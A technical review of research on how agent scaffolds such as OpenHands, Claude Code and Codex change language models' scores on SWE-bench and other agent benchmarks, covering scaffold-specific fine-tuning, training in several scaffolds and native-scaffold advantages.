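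SWE-Lego-Qwen3-32B is a version of Qwen3-32B fine-tuned on OpenHands trajectories. Thangarajah and colleagues list its score on SWE-bench Verified as 52.6% in OpenHands and 44.2% in Claude Code, which is 8.4 points lower. But Qwen3-32B was already 5.8 points worse in Claude Code before fine-tuning, scoring 23.2% there and 29.0% in OpenHands. Fine-tuning therefore added 23.6 points in OpenHands and 21.0 in Claude Code, a difference of only 2.6 points. With 500 tasks and one attempt at each, the standard error of that difference is about 4 points if the four scores are independent, so the true gain could easily be the same in both scaffolds.

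When starting scores are far apart, the comparison between scaffolds can depend on whether gains are measured in percentage points or in odds. In mini-swe-agent, the same training raised the score from 8.0% to 37.6%, a gain 6 points larger than in OpenHands. But the odds of success rose about sevenfold in mini-swe-agent, compared with 2.7-fold in OpenHands. The choice of measure hardly matters when comparing OpenHands with Claude Code, because the odds rose 2.7-fold and 2.6-fold.

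A large interaction can arise because training taught the model conventions that help only in scaffold A, or because training damaged its ability to work in B. The gain in B helps to distinguish these causes, because damage can make it negative.

### Four fine-tuned models in four scaffolds

Thangarajah and colleagues built a program that intercepts a scaffold's requests and sends them to any chosen model, so that even Claude Code can run a model from another company. They compared four fine-tuned models with their starting models. Each cell gives the percentage of SWE-bench Verified solved, with the gain over the starting model in brackets:

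| Model | OpenHands | Claude Code | OpenCode | mini-swe-agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B (starting model) | 29.0 | 23.2 | 18.4 | 8.0 |
| SWE-Lego | 52.6 (+23.6) | 44.2 (+21.0) | 8.4 (−10.0) | 37.6 (+29.6) |
| SERA | 54.2 (+25.2) | 33.4 (+10.2) | 35.8 (+17.4) | 26.4 (+18.4) |
| Nex-N1 | 50.5 (+21.5) | 50.8 (+27.6) | 26.2 (+7.8) | 15.6 (+7.6) |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct (starting model) | 25.2 | 26.8 | 27.6 | 14.0 |
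| Nebius | 49.7 (+24.5) | 46.0 (+19.2) | 35.8 (+8.2) | 20.4 (+6.4) |

SWE-Lego and Nebius learned from OpenHands trajectories. SERA came from a different pipeline, and Nex-N1 from trajectories in many formats.

Thangarajah and colleagues stress that scores varied more across scaffolds after fine-tuning. The gaps between the models' best and worst scaffolds were 21.0 and 13.6 points for the starting models and ranged from 27.8 to 44.2 points for the fine-tuned models. They conclude that fine-tuning ties a model to the conventions of its training scaffold.

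The same figures also support a milder conclusion, since 15 of the 16 fine-tuned scores are higher than the starting model's score in the same scaffold, most by a wide margin. SWE-Lego and Nebius gained an average of 24 points in OpenHands and 17 points in the other scaffolds, excluding SWE-Lego's result in OpenCode. Some of the extra spread between scaffolds also comes from the scores being higher overall. Qwen3-32B's best score was 3.6 times its worst, compared with 2.1 times for SERA and 3.3 times for Nex-N1.

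SWE-Lego scored 8.4% in OpenCode because the model writes tool calls in a format that OpenCode's parser cannot read. Most of its runs contained no readable action. This is a spurious failure in METR's sense, so the score is almost no evidence about the model's ability to repair software.

Other faults would have been just as misleading had the researchers missed them. Fine-tuning had left SERA and Nex-N1 with a context limit of 32,768 tokens, which conflicted with Claude Code's built-in 32,000-token output limit. Their requests failed until the researchers extended the models' context windows, and the table gives the scores after this fix. The researchers also tried Codex, but it stopped responding after 10 to 18 exchanges and produced no patches, so they left it out.

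Nebius is the best evidence in the table for a real dependence on the training scaffold. It gained 24.5 points in OpenHands, 8.2 in OpenCode and 6.4 in mini-swe-agent. The OpenHands gain is therefore 16 and 18 points larger than the other two, differences of about four standard errors. The OpenHands figures may be somewhat too high, though, because for all four fine-tuned models they come from earlier publications, whose settings may differ from those of the new runs. SERA's figure, for example, was measured with a 64,000-token context window.

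### The planning explanation

Thangarajah and colleagues attribute the uneven gains to planning, which they divide into explicit and implicit. In explicit planning, the model writes a plan before changing any code. Implicit planning covers how a model divides up its work, when it stops exploring and starts editing, and how it reacts to failures. On this account, a model fine-tuned in OpenHands has learned to plan the way OpenHands encourages, so it does worse in a scaffold that organises the work differently.

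Asking two of the fine-tuned models to write a plan before starting raised their OpenCode scores, from 35.8% to 38.0% for Nebius and from 26.2% to 28.0% for Nex-N1. This recovered only a small part of the difference between scaffolds, as the models had scored 13.9 and 24.3 points lower in OpenCode than in OpenHands.

The researchers then gave plans of different quality to another model, Qwen3-Coder-30B, always in Claude Code. It solved 42.8% of tasks without a plan, 48.2% with its own plan, 49.2% with one from a much larger Qwen model and 57.8% with one from Claude Sonnet 4.5. The paper argues that the 15-point gain from Sonnet's plans exceeds the losses from switching scaffolds. That gain is larger than SWE-Lego's 8.4-point drop in Claude Code, but smaller than Nebius's 29.3-point drop from OpenHands to mini-swe-agent.

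The stronger model had up to 500 turns to explore the code, so besides providing structure, its plan could name the faulty function and describe the repair. Such a plan would probably help in every scaffold, including the one where a model trained. Connecting planning with the interaction would require showing that the same plans help less in the training scaffold than in other scaffolds.

Their last experiment comes closer. They fine-tuned Qwen3-Coder-30B on the 576 successful Claude Code trajectories they had collected from GLM-4.7, each consisting of a planning phase followed by the repair, and tested the result in three scaffolds:

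| Scaffold | Starting model | Fine-tuned model | Gain without plans | Gain when both models write plans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code (training scaffold) | 42.8 | 52.8 | +10.0 | +7.6 |
| OpenCode | 46.0 | 47.6 | +1.6 | +2.0 |
| mini-swe-agent | 35.4 | 39.2 | +3.8 | +5.2 |

(The first two columns of scores are without plans. The paper's headline gains of 13.0, 3.4 and 7.0 points are larger because they compare the fine-tuned model with a plan to the starting model without one.)

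The model improved in all three scaffolds, which the paper takes as evidence of a general planning skill. But without plans, the gain was 8.4 points larger in Claude Code than in OpenCode, so most of the improvement did not carry over from the training scaffold. The results also fit the paper's explanation poorly. A planning skill should carry over better to OpenCode, which has a planning phase like Claude Code's, than to mini-swe-agent, which has none. But the gain was smaller in OpenCode than in mini-swe-agent, although the difference is within the margin of error. In Claude Code, writing a plan helped the fine-tuned model less than the starting model (3.0 points compared with 5.4).

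A second copy was trained only on the planning phases and still reached 53.8% in Claude Code without writing a plan. Thangarajah and colleagues infer that it had learned Claude Code's implicit way of planning. But a planning phase in Claude Code consists largely of reading and searching files, and each task supplied about 25 training samples, so the copy also had plenty of practice with Claude Code's tool calls.

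The researchers acknowledge that scaffolds differ not only in planning but also in tool schemas, parsers, turn management and context handling. They leave it to future work to vary each of these while holding planning fixed. They also suggest training on the repair phases alone, or on trajectories with poor plans, to separate the benefit of planning from the benefit of general practice on successful runs. The experiments establish that good plans raise scores, but without such tests they don't establish that differences in planning cause the drop in scores when a model moves to a different scaffold.

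A smaller change of scaffold did not visibly reduce performance. In a later version of Claude Code with updated tool schemas, the fine-tuned model solved 54.6% of tasks without a plan, slightly more than in the version it was trained in. The starting model did not run in the later version, so it is unknown how much fine-tuning improved performance there.

### A crossed experiment

The four models in the first comparison came from different developers, who used different data and methods. Peng, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Orchard*, removed most of these differences. They fine-tuned two copies of Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking, each on about 12,000 successful trajectories from the same teacher model and the same collection of software issues. One copy learned from trajectories in mini-swe-agent and the other from trajectories in OpenHands. Their scores on SWE-bench Verified were:

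| Training scaffold | Tested in mini-swe-agent | Tested in OpenHands |
|---|---|---|
| mini-swe-agent | 57.9% | 19.0% |
| OpenHands | 28.0% | 53.5% |

Each copy did well in its own scaffold and much worse in the other. The copy trained in mini-swe-agent lost about two thirds of its score, and the copy trained in OpenHands lost nearly half. The starting model scored 22.0% in OpenHands, and its score in mini-swe-agent, *x*, is missing. Adding the two interactions removes the need for it:

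```
copy trained in mini-swe-agent:  (57.9 − x) − (19.0 − 22.0) = 60.9 − x
copy trained in OpenHands:       (53.5 − 22.0) − (28.0 − x) =  3.5 + x
sum                                                         = 64.4
```

The average interaction is therefore 32.2 points, whatever the value of *x*. This is far larger than chance could explain, and far larger than most of the interactions in the previous table. Training on 12,000 examples of successful repairs in mini-swe-agent brought no measurable benefit in OpenHands, where the trained copy scored 19.0%. That is slightly below the starting model's score, though the difference is small enough to be chance.

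Much of the disagreement with Thangarajah and colleagues comes from the groups comparing different scaffolds. Nebius, which was also trained in OpenHands, fell from 49.7% to 20.4% when moved to mini-swe-agent, and the comparable copy in Peng and colleagues' experiment fell from 53.5% to 28.0%. The small interactions in the earlier table came mostly from moving between OpenHands and Claude Code, which both give the model separate tools for working with files. Thangarajah and colleagues also had no model trained only in mini-swe-agent, so they could not have observed the largest drop, from 57.9% to 19.0%.

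The baseline accounts for more of the difference in scores between scaffolds. SWE-Lego scored 15 points lower in mini-swe-agent than in OpenHands, but its starting model scored 21 points lower, so training improved the score more in mini-swe-agent. Without *x*, the starting model's score in the same scaffold, nobody can tell whether the 28.0% in Peng and colleagues' table represents a large gain from training, a small one or none.

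Even so, SWE-Lego did much better in mini-swe-agent than Nebius, which was trained in the same scaffold as SWE-Lego. The two models had different starting points, and SWE-Lego's developers masked errors in the training trajectories and ordered the tasks in a curriculum. Any of these differences could have contributed to the gap, so the training scaffold alone does not determine how well a model transfers.

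The crossed experiment does not show how much of the drop came from unreadable calls and how much from poor decisions. If the copy trained in mini-swe-agent kept all its skill in OpenHands, and its score fell only because some calls did not get through, then the calls got through in about a third of its runs (19.0/57.9). If nearly all the calls were valid, then the model had become much worse at choosing what to do.

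Peng and colleagues found both kinds of failure in models released by other teams. Scale-SWE has a reported score of 64.0% in OpenHands, but it wrote malformed tool calls in the two other scaffolds they tried and received no score. OpenSWE-32B still wrote valid calls but fell from 54.9% in mini-swe-agent to 3.6% in Kimi-CLI, a coding scaffold from Moonshot AI.

### Imitation and reinforcement learning

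All these models learned by imitating trajectories. Reinforcement learning may make a model less dependent on its training scaffold.

Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Sandbox for Training Machine Learning Engineering Agents*, tested both methods on tasks where an agent has to build a predictive model from a dataset. Reinforcement learning on such tasks is normally very slow because each attempt involves training a model. The researchers generated 848 artificial tasks with 50 to 200 data points each, which cut the average running time of the agent's code from 196 seconds to 14. They trained one version of each Qwen3 model on these tasks with reinforcement learning in a ReAct scaffold, and another to imitate Claude Sonnet 4.5's trajectories on the 60 real tasks from which the artificial ones were derived.

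The researchers then tested both versions on MLE-Dojo, a set of 62 tasks from the competition site Kaggle, in two scaffolds they had not used for reinforcement learning. The table gives the percentage of tasks with a valid submission:

| Model and test scaffold | Starting model | Fine-tuned by imitation | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30B, MLE-Agent | 71.0 | 17.7 | 83.9 |
| 30B, AIDE | 59.7 | 66.1 | 77.4 |
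| 14B, MLE-Agent | 27.4 | 3.2 | 40.3 |
| 14B, AIDE | 74.2 | 62.9 | 75.8 |

After imitation training, the 30-billion-parameter model lost 53 points in MLE-Agent but gained 6 in AIDE, so the effect of the training differed by about 60 points between two unfamiliar scaffolds. An evaluator who had tried only AIDE would have seen no sign of damage. The version trained by reinforcement learning gained 13 points in one scaffold and 18 in the other, a difference of 5 points that is well within the margin of error.

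A second measure suggests what went wrong. MLE-Dojo also compares each result with those of human competitors, and the average score in MLE-Agent fell from 29.1 for the starting model to 7.3 for the imitation-trained version. If invalid submissions count as zero, both versions averaged about 41 on their valid ones. Imitation apparently left the quality of the finished work unchanged and took away the ability to deliver it in this scaffold. (The second average rests on only 11 submissions, perhaps on the easier tasks.)

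The comparison does not show that reinforcement learning is inherently better at this. The imitation data covered only 60 tasks, compared with 848 for reinforcement learning, and variety alone could make a model more adaptable. The reward also gave 30% of its weight to producing a valid output file, so the version trained with reinforcement learning practiced directly what the table measures. Its advantage is less consistent by other measures. On 22 easier Kaggle tasks in AIDE, all three versions of the 30-billion-parameter model won medals on 13.6%.

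Still, there are plausible reasons for a difference. Fine-tuning on another model's trajectories trains the student to copy that model's wording and formatting at every step, whether or not they help. Reinforcement learning changes how the model writes tool calls mainly where a change affects the reward. The objective that Zhou and colleagues describe also penalizes moving too far from a reference model, which should help preserve abilities that the training tasks don't use.

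Peng and colleagues found that heavy imitation can change the effect of later reinforcement learning. They applied reinforcement learning to two versions of their model, one trained to imitate 512 trajectories and the other 107,000. Both improved on SWE-bench Verified. On issues in other programming languages, the 512-trajectory version rose from 22.0% to 28.7%, while the 107,000-trajectory version fell slightly from 51.0%. All these tests used mini-swe-agent, so they concern new tasks, not new scaffolds. Peng and colleagues interpret the result as specialisation, which could plausibly also narrow the range of scaffolds in which a model works well.

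### Training in several scaffolds

The obvious remedy is to train in more than one scaffold. Yu, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *OpenForge RL*, compared the two approaches on everyday office tasks, such as reading email and updating a support ticket. They trained Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking by imitation and then by reinforcement learning, either only in ZeroClaw or in ZeroClaw, OpenClaw and Codex together. OpenClaw is an open-source personal assistant, and ZeroClaw is a lightweight version of it. The tasks and the training recipe were the same. The table gives success rates on the benchmark ClawEval, with the gain over the starting model in brackets:

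| Trained in | ZeroClaw | OpenClaw | Codex |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither (starting model) | 32.5 | 11.4 | 12.2 |
| ZeroClaw only | 46.0 (+13.5) | 14.7 (+3.3) | 16.8 (+4.6) |
| All three | 48.5 (+16.0) | 20.9 (+9.5) | 32.5 (+20.3) |

Between a quarter and a third of the gain from training in ZeroClaw carried over to the other two scaffolds. Training in all three worked much better, but the last row does not measure transfer, because the model had practised in every scaffold it was tested in. It shows that one model can learn several scaffolds at once without getting worse in any of them. The ZeroClaw score rose slightly, although the model probably practised less there.

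The starting model had more trouble with Codex and OpenClaw because it had to find and read text files describing the benchmark's tools. Yu and colleagues used these files because neither scaffold easily accepts custom tools. Familiarity with this arrangement may account for a good part of the extra 15.7 points that the second model gained in Codex. Even after training, OpenClaw remained the hardest scaffold, and it used much longer prompts than the others.

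A model may need only a little training in a second scaffold to work well there. Peng and colleagues trained their full model on about 107,000 trajectories, 11% from OpenHands and the rest from mini-swe-agent. Before reinforcement learning, it scored 64.3% in mini-swe-agent and 62.1% in OpenHands. The copy trained only on mini-swe-agent trajectories scored 19.0% in OpenHands, so the roughly 12,000 OpenHands trajectories probably account for most of the difference. The full model also had more tasks and a second teacher, which may have helped too. The researchers discarded trajectories in which a teacher called tools that the scaffold did not offer, an error that Qwen3.5-397B sometimes made in OpenHands.

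It is harder to establish that training in several scaffolds helps in one the model has never used. The same model scored 45.0% in Kimi-CLI, which did not appear in its training data. That is far above OpenSWE-32B's 3.6%, but the two models differ in many other ways, and the gain from training can't be calculated without the starting model's score in Kimi-CLI. Nex-N1's training data covered many formats, but it gained only 7.8 points in OpenCode and 7.6 in mini-swe-agent, compared with 27.6 in Claude Code. Thangarajah and colleagues conclude from this that simply mixing scaffolds is not enough.

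The KwaiKAT team, which develops the coding model KAT-Coder, argues that the kind of variety matters more than the number of scaffolds. In *KAT-Coder-V2.5 Technical Report* (2026), the team describes three ways in which a model can overfit to a single scaffold, and varies the training scaffolds to counter each of them:

| What the model overfits to | What happens in a new scaffold | What the team varies in training |
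|---|---|---|
| Format | More calls that the parser cannot read | Structured function calls, code blocks in text, and tags |
| Context structure | Worse decisions when the history has a different layout | Full history, a sliding window, summaries, and different ways of cutting long results |
| Control flow | No planning or reflection unless the scaffold asks for it | Simple loops, and loops with explicit planning and reflection |

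Nex-N1's varied formats most directly address the first row. A model that has learned to write tool calls in ten formats can still depend on seeing its full history, or on a scaffold that signals when to reflect.

The team applies this variety during reinforcement learning, in scaffolds that include mini-swe-agent, Claude Code, Codex, OpenClaw and OpenHands. It uses mini-swe-agent for clean training signals because that scaffold never compresses the history. The others are closer to real use, where the model often has to continue from a shortened record. The team also changes the names of tools, their arguments and the format of their results, but not what the tools do. The model then sees the same task through several equivalent interfaces, so memorising any one of them has little benefit. The reward stays the same in every version because it depends on the results of the software's tests.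 To teach recovery, the team also exposes the model to missing software packages, commands that fail temporarily and results that break off early.

KwaiKAT's reward also penalizes tool calls that fail because an argument is missing or wrong. This should discourage errors like the invented fields Ronacher found, but only if the scaffold reports the error.

This design is a sensible response to the failures that other groups have measured. But KAT-Coder-V2.5's published benchmark results are weak evidence that the design works, because the team ran all six benchmarks in Claude Code, which was one of the training scaffolds. A better test would be to train one copy of a model in a single scaffold and another copy in several, with the same total number of attempts, and then compare both with the starting model in a scaffold that neither copy was trained in. Yu and colleagues could come close to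 this by leaving Codex out of their training mixture and then testing the model in Codex.

Alibaba's Qwen team has also trained models in several scaffolds, including OpenHands and Claude Code. According to Thangarajah and colleagues, the technical report on its Qwen3-Coder-Next model found that models trained in OpenHands transferred poorly to SWE-agent, an older and fuller relative of mini-swe-agent, while models trained in SWE-agent transferred moderately well to OpenHands. In Peng and colleagues' experiment, the copy trained in OpenHands kept slightly more of its score after the move. The two results do not contradict each other, because they involve different scaffolds, but they do not establish a simple rule about whether it is better to train in a rich or a minimal scaffold.

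Some developers now publish results from more than one scaffold. The Qwen team did so for Qwen3-Coder-Next, and DeepSeek's technical report, *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), includes an evaluation across agent scaffolds and gives the configuration of each. Thangarajah and colleagues recommend that every published score come with at least one from a scaffold outside the training data. Such results would be much more useful if they included the starting model's score in each scaffold. Without it, a reader cannot tell whether a low score is due to the model transferring badly or to a scaffold in which every model does badly.

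## Whether a developer's own scaffold scores highest

If training makes a model dependent on the scaffold it was trained in, the model should score highest in its own developer's scaffold. Some small open models do lose at least half their score when run in a different scaffold. Frontier models are harder to study because their developers train them on much more varied data and rarely disclose which scaffolds produced it.

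If the prediction is right, Claude Code should help Claude, and Codex should help GPT models, more than either helps other companies' models. A model's high score in its developer's own scaffold is not enough to confirm this, since a good scaffold might help every model.

### METR's test of Claude Code and Codex

METR measures most time horizons with its general-purpose scaffolds, ReAct and Triframe, and some readers suspected that Claude Code and Codex would give longer ones. In February 2026 METR published a comparison of Opus 4.5 in Claude Code and GPT-5 in Codex with its earlier measurements of Opus 4.5 in ReAct and GPT-5 in Triframe. It changed Claude Code and Codex only slightly, so that they showed the model how many tokens it had left and retried requests that timed out.

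METR reports the share of bootstrap samples in which each scaffold had the longer time horizon. A bootstrap imitates repeating the experiment with different tasks. It draws many random samples from the original tasks, with some tasks appearing more than once in a sample and others not at all, and recalculates both time horizons for each sample.

Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7% of samples, which is close to chance, and Codex beat Triframe in 14.5%. These percentages are not shares of tasks, and they don't measure the size of a lead. For a significant difference at the usual 5% level, Codex would have had to win fewer than 2.5% or more than 97.5% of samples. If the differences are roughly normally distributed, 14.5% puts the estimate about one standard error in Triframe's favour, which is only weak evidence against Codex.

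METR also checked whether technical faults had held the native scaffolds back. It read the transcripts for tasks where the native scaffolds had done much worse than the general scaffolds. In some cases the scoring code had rejected correct answers because of extra spaces or line breaks, and METR rescored those runs. Because METR checked only tasks where the native scaffolds had done badly, any bias in the search probably favored them.

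The token budget, which was 8 million for Opus 4.5 and 16 million for GPT-5, may also have been a handicap. Opus 4.5's results in Claude Code had not clearly levelled off by the end of the budget, so METR reran this combination with 32 million tokens. The preliminary time horizon barely changed.

Behaviour in the transcripts may explain why a native scaffold might not help. GPT-5 often finished a run in Codex with a short report to a nonexistent user, including offers such as "If you want, I can also commit these changes to git." METR suspects that the lack of dialogue put the model outside its usual conditions. In one Claude Code run, Opus 4.5 made a four-step plan, identified its solution as poor only at the fourth step, and submitted it anyway. On a task with a limited number of queries, it several times used most of them in a script that did not print the results.

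METR thinks both native scaffolds might do moderately better with prompts that discourage giving up early. It also notes that it did not test GPT-5-Codex, a version of GPT-5 that may be much better at using Codex. METR doubts that this version would more than double the time horizon, but even a doubling would be important. METR estimates that time horizons have doubled about every 131 days since 2023, so a doubling from the scaffold would equal about four months of progress. Earlier METR tests, which included GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in Codex and Sonnet 3.7 and Opus 4 in Claude Code, partly address this gap and showed no major improvement.

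According to a footnote, Opus 4.5 seemed to do better in ReAct than in Triframe in preliminary runs, while GPT-5 seemed to do better in Triframe. METR therefore compared each native scaffold with what was apparently the better of its own two scaffolds for that model. An evaluator who used only one general scaffold for both models might have found that one of them did better in its native scaffold.

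### The CORE-Bench result

A test by the Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL), which runs many models in standard scaffolds, had pointed the other way two months earlier. CORE-Bench gives an agent the code and data from a scientific paper and asks it to reproduce particular results. HAL's standard scaffold for it is CORE-Agent. The researcher Nicholas Carlini told HAL that Opus 4.5 did far better in a scaffold built on Claude Code, and HAL confirmed this in *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)*. The accuracies, in per cent, were:

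| Model | CORE-Agent | Claude Code |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5 | 42 | 78 |
| Sonnet 4.5 | 44 | 62 |
| Sonnet 4 | 33 | 47 |
| Opus 4.1 | 51 | almost 10 points lower |

HAL then raised the score from 78% to 95% by correcting the grading. The acceptable range for each answer came from three manual runs. When those runs gave identical results, the range had no width, and tiny rounding differences counted as errors. Other questions had more than one reasonable reading. HAL accepted Opus 4.5's answers on eight tasks and removed a ninth that was no longer reproducible. The scaffold therefore accounts only for the earlier rise from 42% to 78%.

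A score of 95% left only two failures, so the benchmark has roughly 40 tasks. The 36-point gain for Opus 4.5 is then about 3.5 standard errors, which is very unlikely to be chance. The differences for the other three models are between 0.9 and 1.6 standard errors, and any one of them could be noise.

HAL has not established what caused the gap, but it offers two hypotheses. The first is that Anthropic tuned the Claude 4.5 models to work well with Claude Code. The second is that CORE-Agent's detailed instructions helped weaker models but hindered stronger ones. Either can explain why Opus 4.5 scored below the older Opus 4.1 in CORE-Agent.

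METR's result somewhat favours the second hypothesis. If Opus 4.5 needed Claude Code to perform well, it should have done badly in ReAct too, but METR found no difference between Claude Code and ReAct. The tasks were different, so this is indirect evidence. Running Opus 4.5 on CORE-Bench in a plain loop with a shell would be a better test. A score near 78% would mean that CORE-Agent had lowered the model's score, and a score near 42% would mean that Claude Code offers something other scaffolds lack.

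### Native scaffolds in 2026

Later comparisons cover newer models and more scaffolds. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Finding the Right Fit*, ran Claude Opus 5 and GPT-6 Astra in their native scaffolds and in four others: OpenHands, Pi, DeepSeek's own scaffold, and a coding agent that the researchers assembled from the framework openJiuwen. The benchmarks were TUA-Bench (120 general terminal tasks), ALE-CLI (99 professional workflows) and part of Terminal-Bench 4 (63 hard command-line tasks). The average scores, in per cent, were:

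| Model and benchmark | Native scaffold | Average of the other four | Best of the other four |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5, TUA-Bench | 68.9 | 61.9 | 65.4 |
| Opus 5, ALE-CLI | 54.3 | 49.5 | 53.1 |
| Opus 5, Terminal-Bench 4 | 49.2 | 40.9 | 57.1 |
| GPT-6 Astra, TUA-Bench | 63.7 | 64.3 | 66.4 |
| GPT-6 Astra, ALE-CLI | 56.3 | 54.5 | 58.5 |
| GPT-6 Astra, Terminal-Bench 4 | 55.6 | 54.0 | 60.3 |

The native scaffold came first in two of six comparisons. This is little evidence of an advantage, since it would be expected to come first in about one of the six if all five scaffolds were equally good. But coming first requires beating the highest of four noisy scores, which luck tends to inflate. With Opus 5, Claude Code scored 5 to 8 points above the average of the other four scaffolds, while with GPT-6 Astra, Codex scored within 2 points of that average. An evaluator who picked a third-party scaffold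 at random would therefore, on average, have measured Claude several points lower and GPT almost the same.

Two studies come closer to testing whether the match between model and scaffold matters, because they ran the same models in both native scaffolds. *PolyWorkBench* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) used 67 multilingual office tasks and reported the best of three runs. Opus 4.8 scored 92.3% in Claude Code and 69.8% in Codex, while GPT-5.5 scored 81.5% and 80.8%. Claude Code's advantage over Codex was about 22 points larger for the Claude model, as the training hypothesis predicts. Much of that difference may come from Claude models having trouble in Codex. The older Opus 4.7 scored about the same in Hermes, an open-source scaffold (80.0%), as in Claude Code (79.7%), but only 61.2% in Codex. Claude may be unfamiliar with Codex's conventions, or the software that connects Codex to another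 company's model may have caused errors.

Yao, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Harness-Bench*, found that OpenAI's models did not score highest in OpenAI's own scaffold, Codex, on general work tasks. They ran ten models in seven scaffolds, once on each of 274 tasks. Codex ranked fifth or sixth for all three GPT-5.6 models and first for both DeepSeek models, though the differences were mostly small. On a separate set of 26 multimodal tasks, Codex ranked first for two of the three GPT models. *SciWorkBench* (2026) ran four models in both Claude Code and Codex on scientific workflows, and neither scaffold was better for all four.

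On programming tasks, models often score almost the same in their developer's own scaffold as in an open-source one. In *Frontier Coding Agents Use Metaprogramming to Adapt to Unfamiliar Programming Languages* (2026), Opus 4.6 in Claude Code solved 64 of 80 problems in each of two obscure languages. In OpenCode, it solved 62 and 63. *Beyond Final Scores* (2026) compared scaffolds on 36 long AI research tasks, with three attempts at each. On a scale from 0 to 1, GPT-5.5 averaged 0.005 higher in Codex than in OpenCode, and Kimi-K2.7-Code averaged 0.009 higher in Kimi's own scaffold.

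*What Does a Harness Buy?* gives a tighter bound on Claude Code's advantage for Claude Opus 5.5. On 391 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, the model solved 95.1% in Claude Code, 93.4% in OpenCode and 93.1% in mini-swe-agent. The 90% intervals put Claude Code's lead between roughly 0 and 4 points. On the 45 hardest tasks, the model solved 36, 37 and 36 in three Claude Code runs, 37 in mini-swe-agent and 38 in OpenCode. Removing either the file-editing tools or the shell from Claude Code changed the score of a related model, Opus 5, by at most one task on those 45. If Opus 5 has habits tied to Claude Code's editing tools, it can evidently work around them on this benchmark.

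### How much a scaffold can change a frontier model's score

Some studies that include no native scaffold for the models they compare find larger effects. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) tested five models on GAIA, a set of questions for general assistants that require web searches, files and several steps of reasoning. Starace registered the hypotheses in advance and gave each model three attempts at 53 easier and 86 harder questions. One scaffold was a plain ReAct loop. A second divided the work among a planner, an actor and a rater, using the same model for all three, and a third had the model write a plan and then carry it out.

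On the harder questions, Opus 4.7 scored 56% in ReAct and 84% with the planner, actor and rater, a gap of 28 points. These scores exclude runs that crashed because Anthropic's software could not read one of its own error codes. The crashes mostly affected the two planning scaffolds, and counting them as wrong answers cuts the gap to 14 points. GPT-5.5's scores on the same questions differed by only 6 points between scaffolds.

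The scaffolds also had different tools. ReAct had a web browser that the model had to navigate, while the other two had a search tool and a text editor. Starace acknowledges that comparisons with ReAct therefore mix the effects of the loop and the tools. The two planning scaffolds had different loops but identical tools, and they raised Opus's log-odds of success over ReAct by almost the same amount (1.20 and 1.29) in the statistical model that excludes the crashed runs. The tools may therefore account for much of the gap. The loop can still matter when the tools are identical, since Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 86.0% on the harder questions in the simpler planning scaffold and 75.2% with the planner, actor and rater. All the models ran with reasoning turned off, which may have made a separate planning step more useful than usual.

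*The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, a workshop paper at the machine-learning conference ICML 2026, found smaller gaps, of at most 8 points. The largest had a 95% interval from 0 to 18 points, so the paper's 50 tasks were too few to rule out a considerable effect.

The paper's 40-fold difference in tokens per solved task may partly reflect differences in how scaffolds count tokens. With Qwen 3.6 Plus, OpenCode used about 1.15 million tokens per solved task and Goose, another open-source scaffold, about 28,000. Goose's total works out to roughly 750 tokens per turn, which is barely enough for the instructions and tool definitions, and each turn normally resends the whole history as well. Goose reports only a single total, and the paper lists token accounting among the likely causes of the gap. OpenCode and OpenHands, which count tokens the same way, differ by a factor of 1.4 for one model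 and 1.8 for the other. In *What Does a Harness Buy?*, the most expensive scaffold cost between 3% and 300% more than the cheapest, depending on the model and tasks.

### Scaffolds compared with progress in models

One way to judge the size of a scaffold effect is to ask how much better a model would have to be to produce the same gain. Davidson and colleagues (2023) did this with the compute-equivalent gain. Let *f*(*C*) be the score of a model trained with an amount of computing power *C*, and let *s*(*C*) be its score with an improvement such as a new scaffold. The compute-equivalent gain *G* is the number that satisfies

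```
s(C) = f(G · C)
```

For example, suppose ten times as much training compute adds 20 points on some benchmark, and scores rise steadily with the logarithm of compute. A scaffold that adds 10 points then has a gain of 10^(10/20), or about 3.2. *Just a Wrapper?*, by Gundlach, Brown and colleagues, builds on this work and reports that some of the techniques in the 2023 study were worth 10 to 100 times as much training compute. LATS, a scaffold that searches through alternative sequences of actions, was worth about 10 times as much.

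A single figure for *G* is useful only if the scaffold helps different models to a similar degree. On CORE-Bench, switching from CORE-Agent to Claude Code gives a *G* well above 1 for Opus 4.5 and apparently below 1 for Opus 4.1. In HAL's data on 18 models, Gundlach and colleagues found that about half of the scaffold changes they examined helped models fairly uniformly, while the rest helped some models and hurt others.

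They also found that, in the most extreme cases, a specialised scaffold reached the same accuracy as HAL's general one for about a hundredth of the cost. They equate this with two years of progress, because the price of a given level of performance falls about tenfold a year. In a regression that already accounted for price and benchmark, adding the scaffold explained more of the remaining variation in scores than adding the model did. *How good is your harness?*, also from ICML 2026, similarly found that choosing the best scaffold on Terminal-Bench 2.0 gained about as much as choosing the best model.

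The share of variance that scaffolds explain depends on which scaffolds are compared, which may be why these results seem to contradict *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, where the scaffold explained only 0.3%. HAL's general scaffold makes the model perform every action by writing Python code, and most of the alternatives target one particular benchmark. Three mature coding scaffolds will differ less. Controlling for price also removes some of the differences between models, because better models often cost more.

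Gundlach and colleagues speculate that Anthropic can train Claude inside Claude Code while adapting Claude Code to Claude, and so gain an advantage outsiders can't easily copy. They note Claude Code's exceptional results on CORE-Bench but say they can't show from their data that this combination is the cause.

### Why the results differ

The choice of alternative scaffold probably explains much of the disagreement. METR compared the native scaffolds with general ones that its staff had developed over several generations of models, while HAL compared Claude Code with a scaffold that may have become a poor fit for newer models. *ClawsBench* (2026) gives more direct evidence. It compared native scaffolds with the open-source assistant OpenClaw on simulated office work, with and without extra written guidance about the tasks. The table gives the native scaffold's lead in percentage points of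 tasks completed:

| Model and native scaffold | Without guidance | With guidance |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, Gemini CLI | +2 | +2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Code | +10 | +5 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Code | +17 | +1 |
| GPT-5.4, Codex | +29 | +6 |

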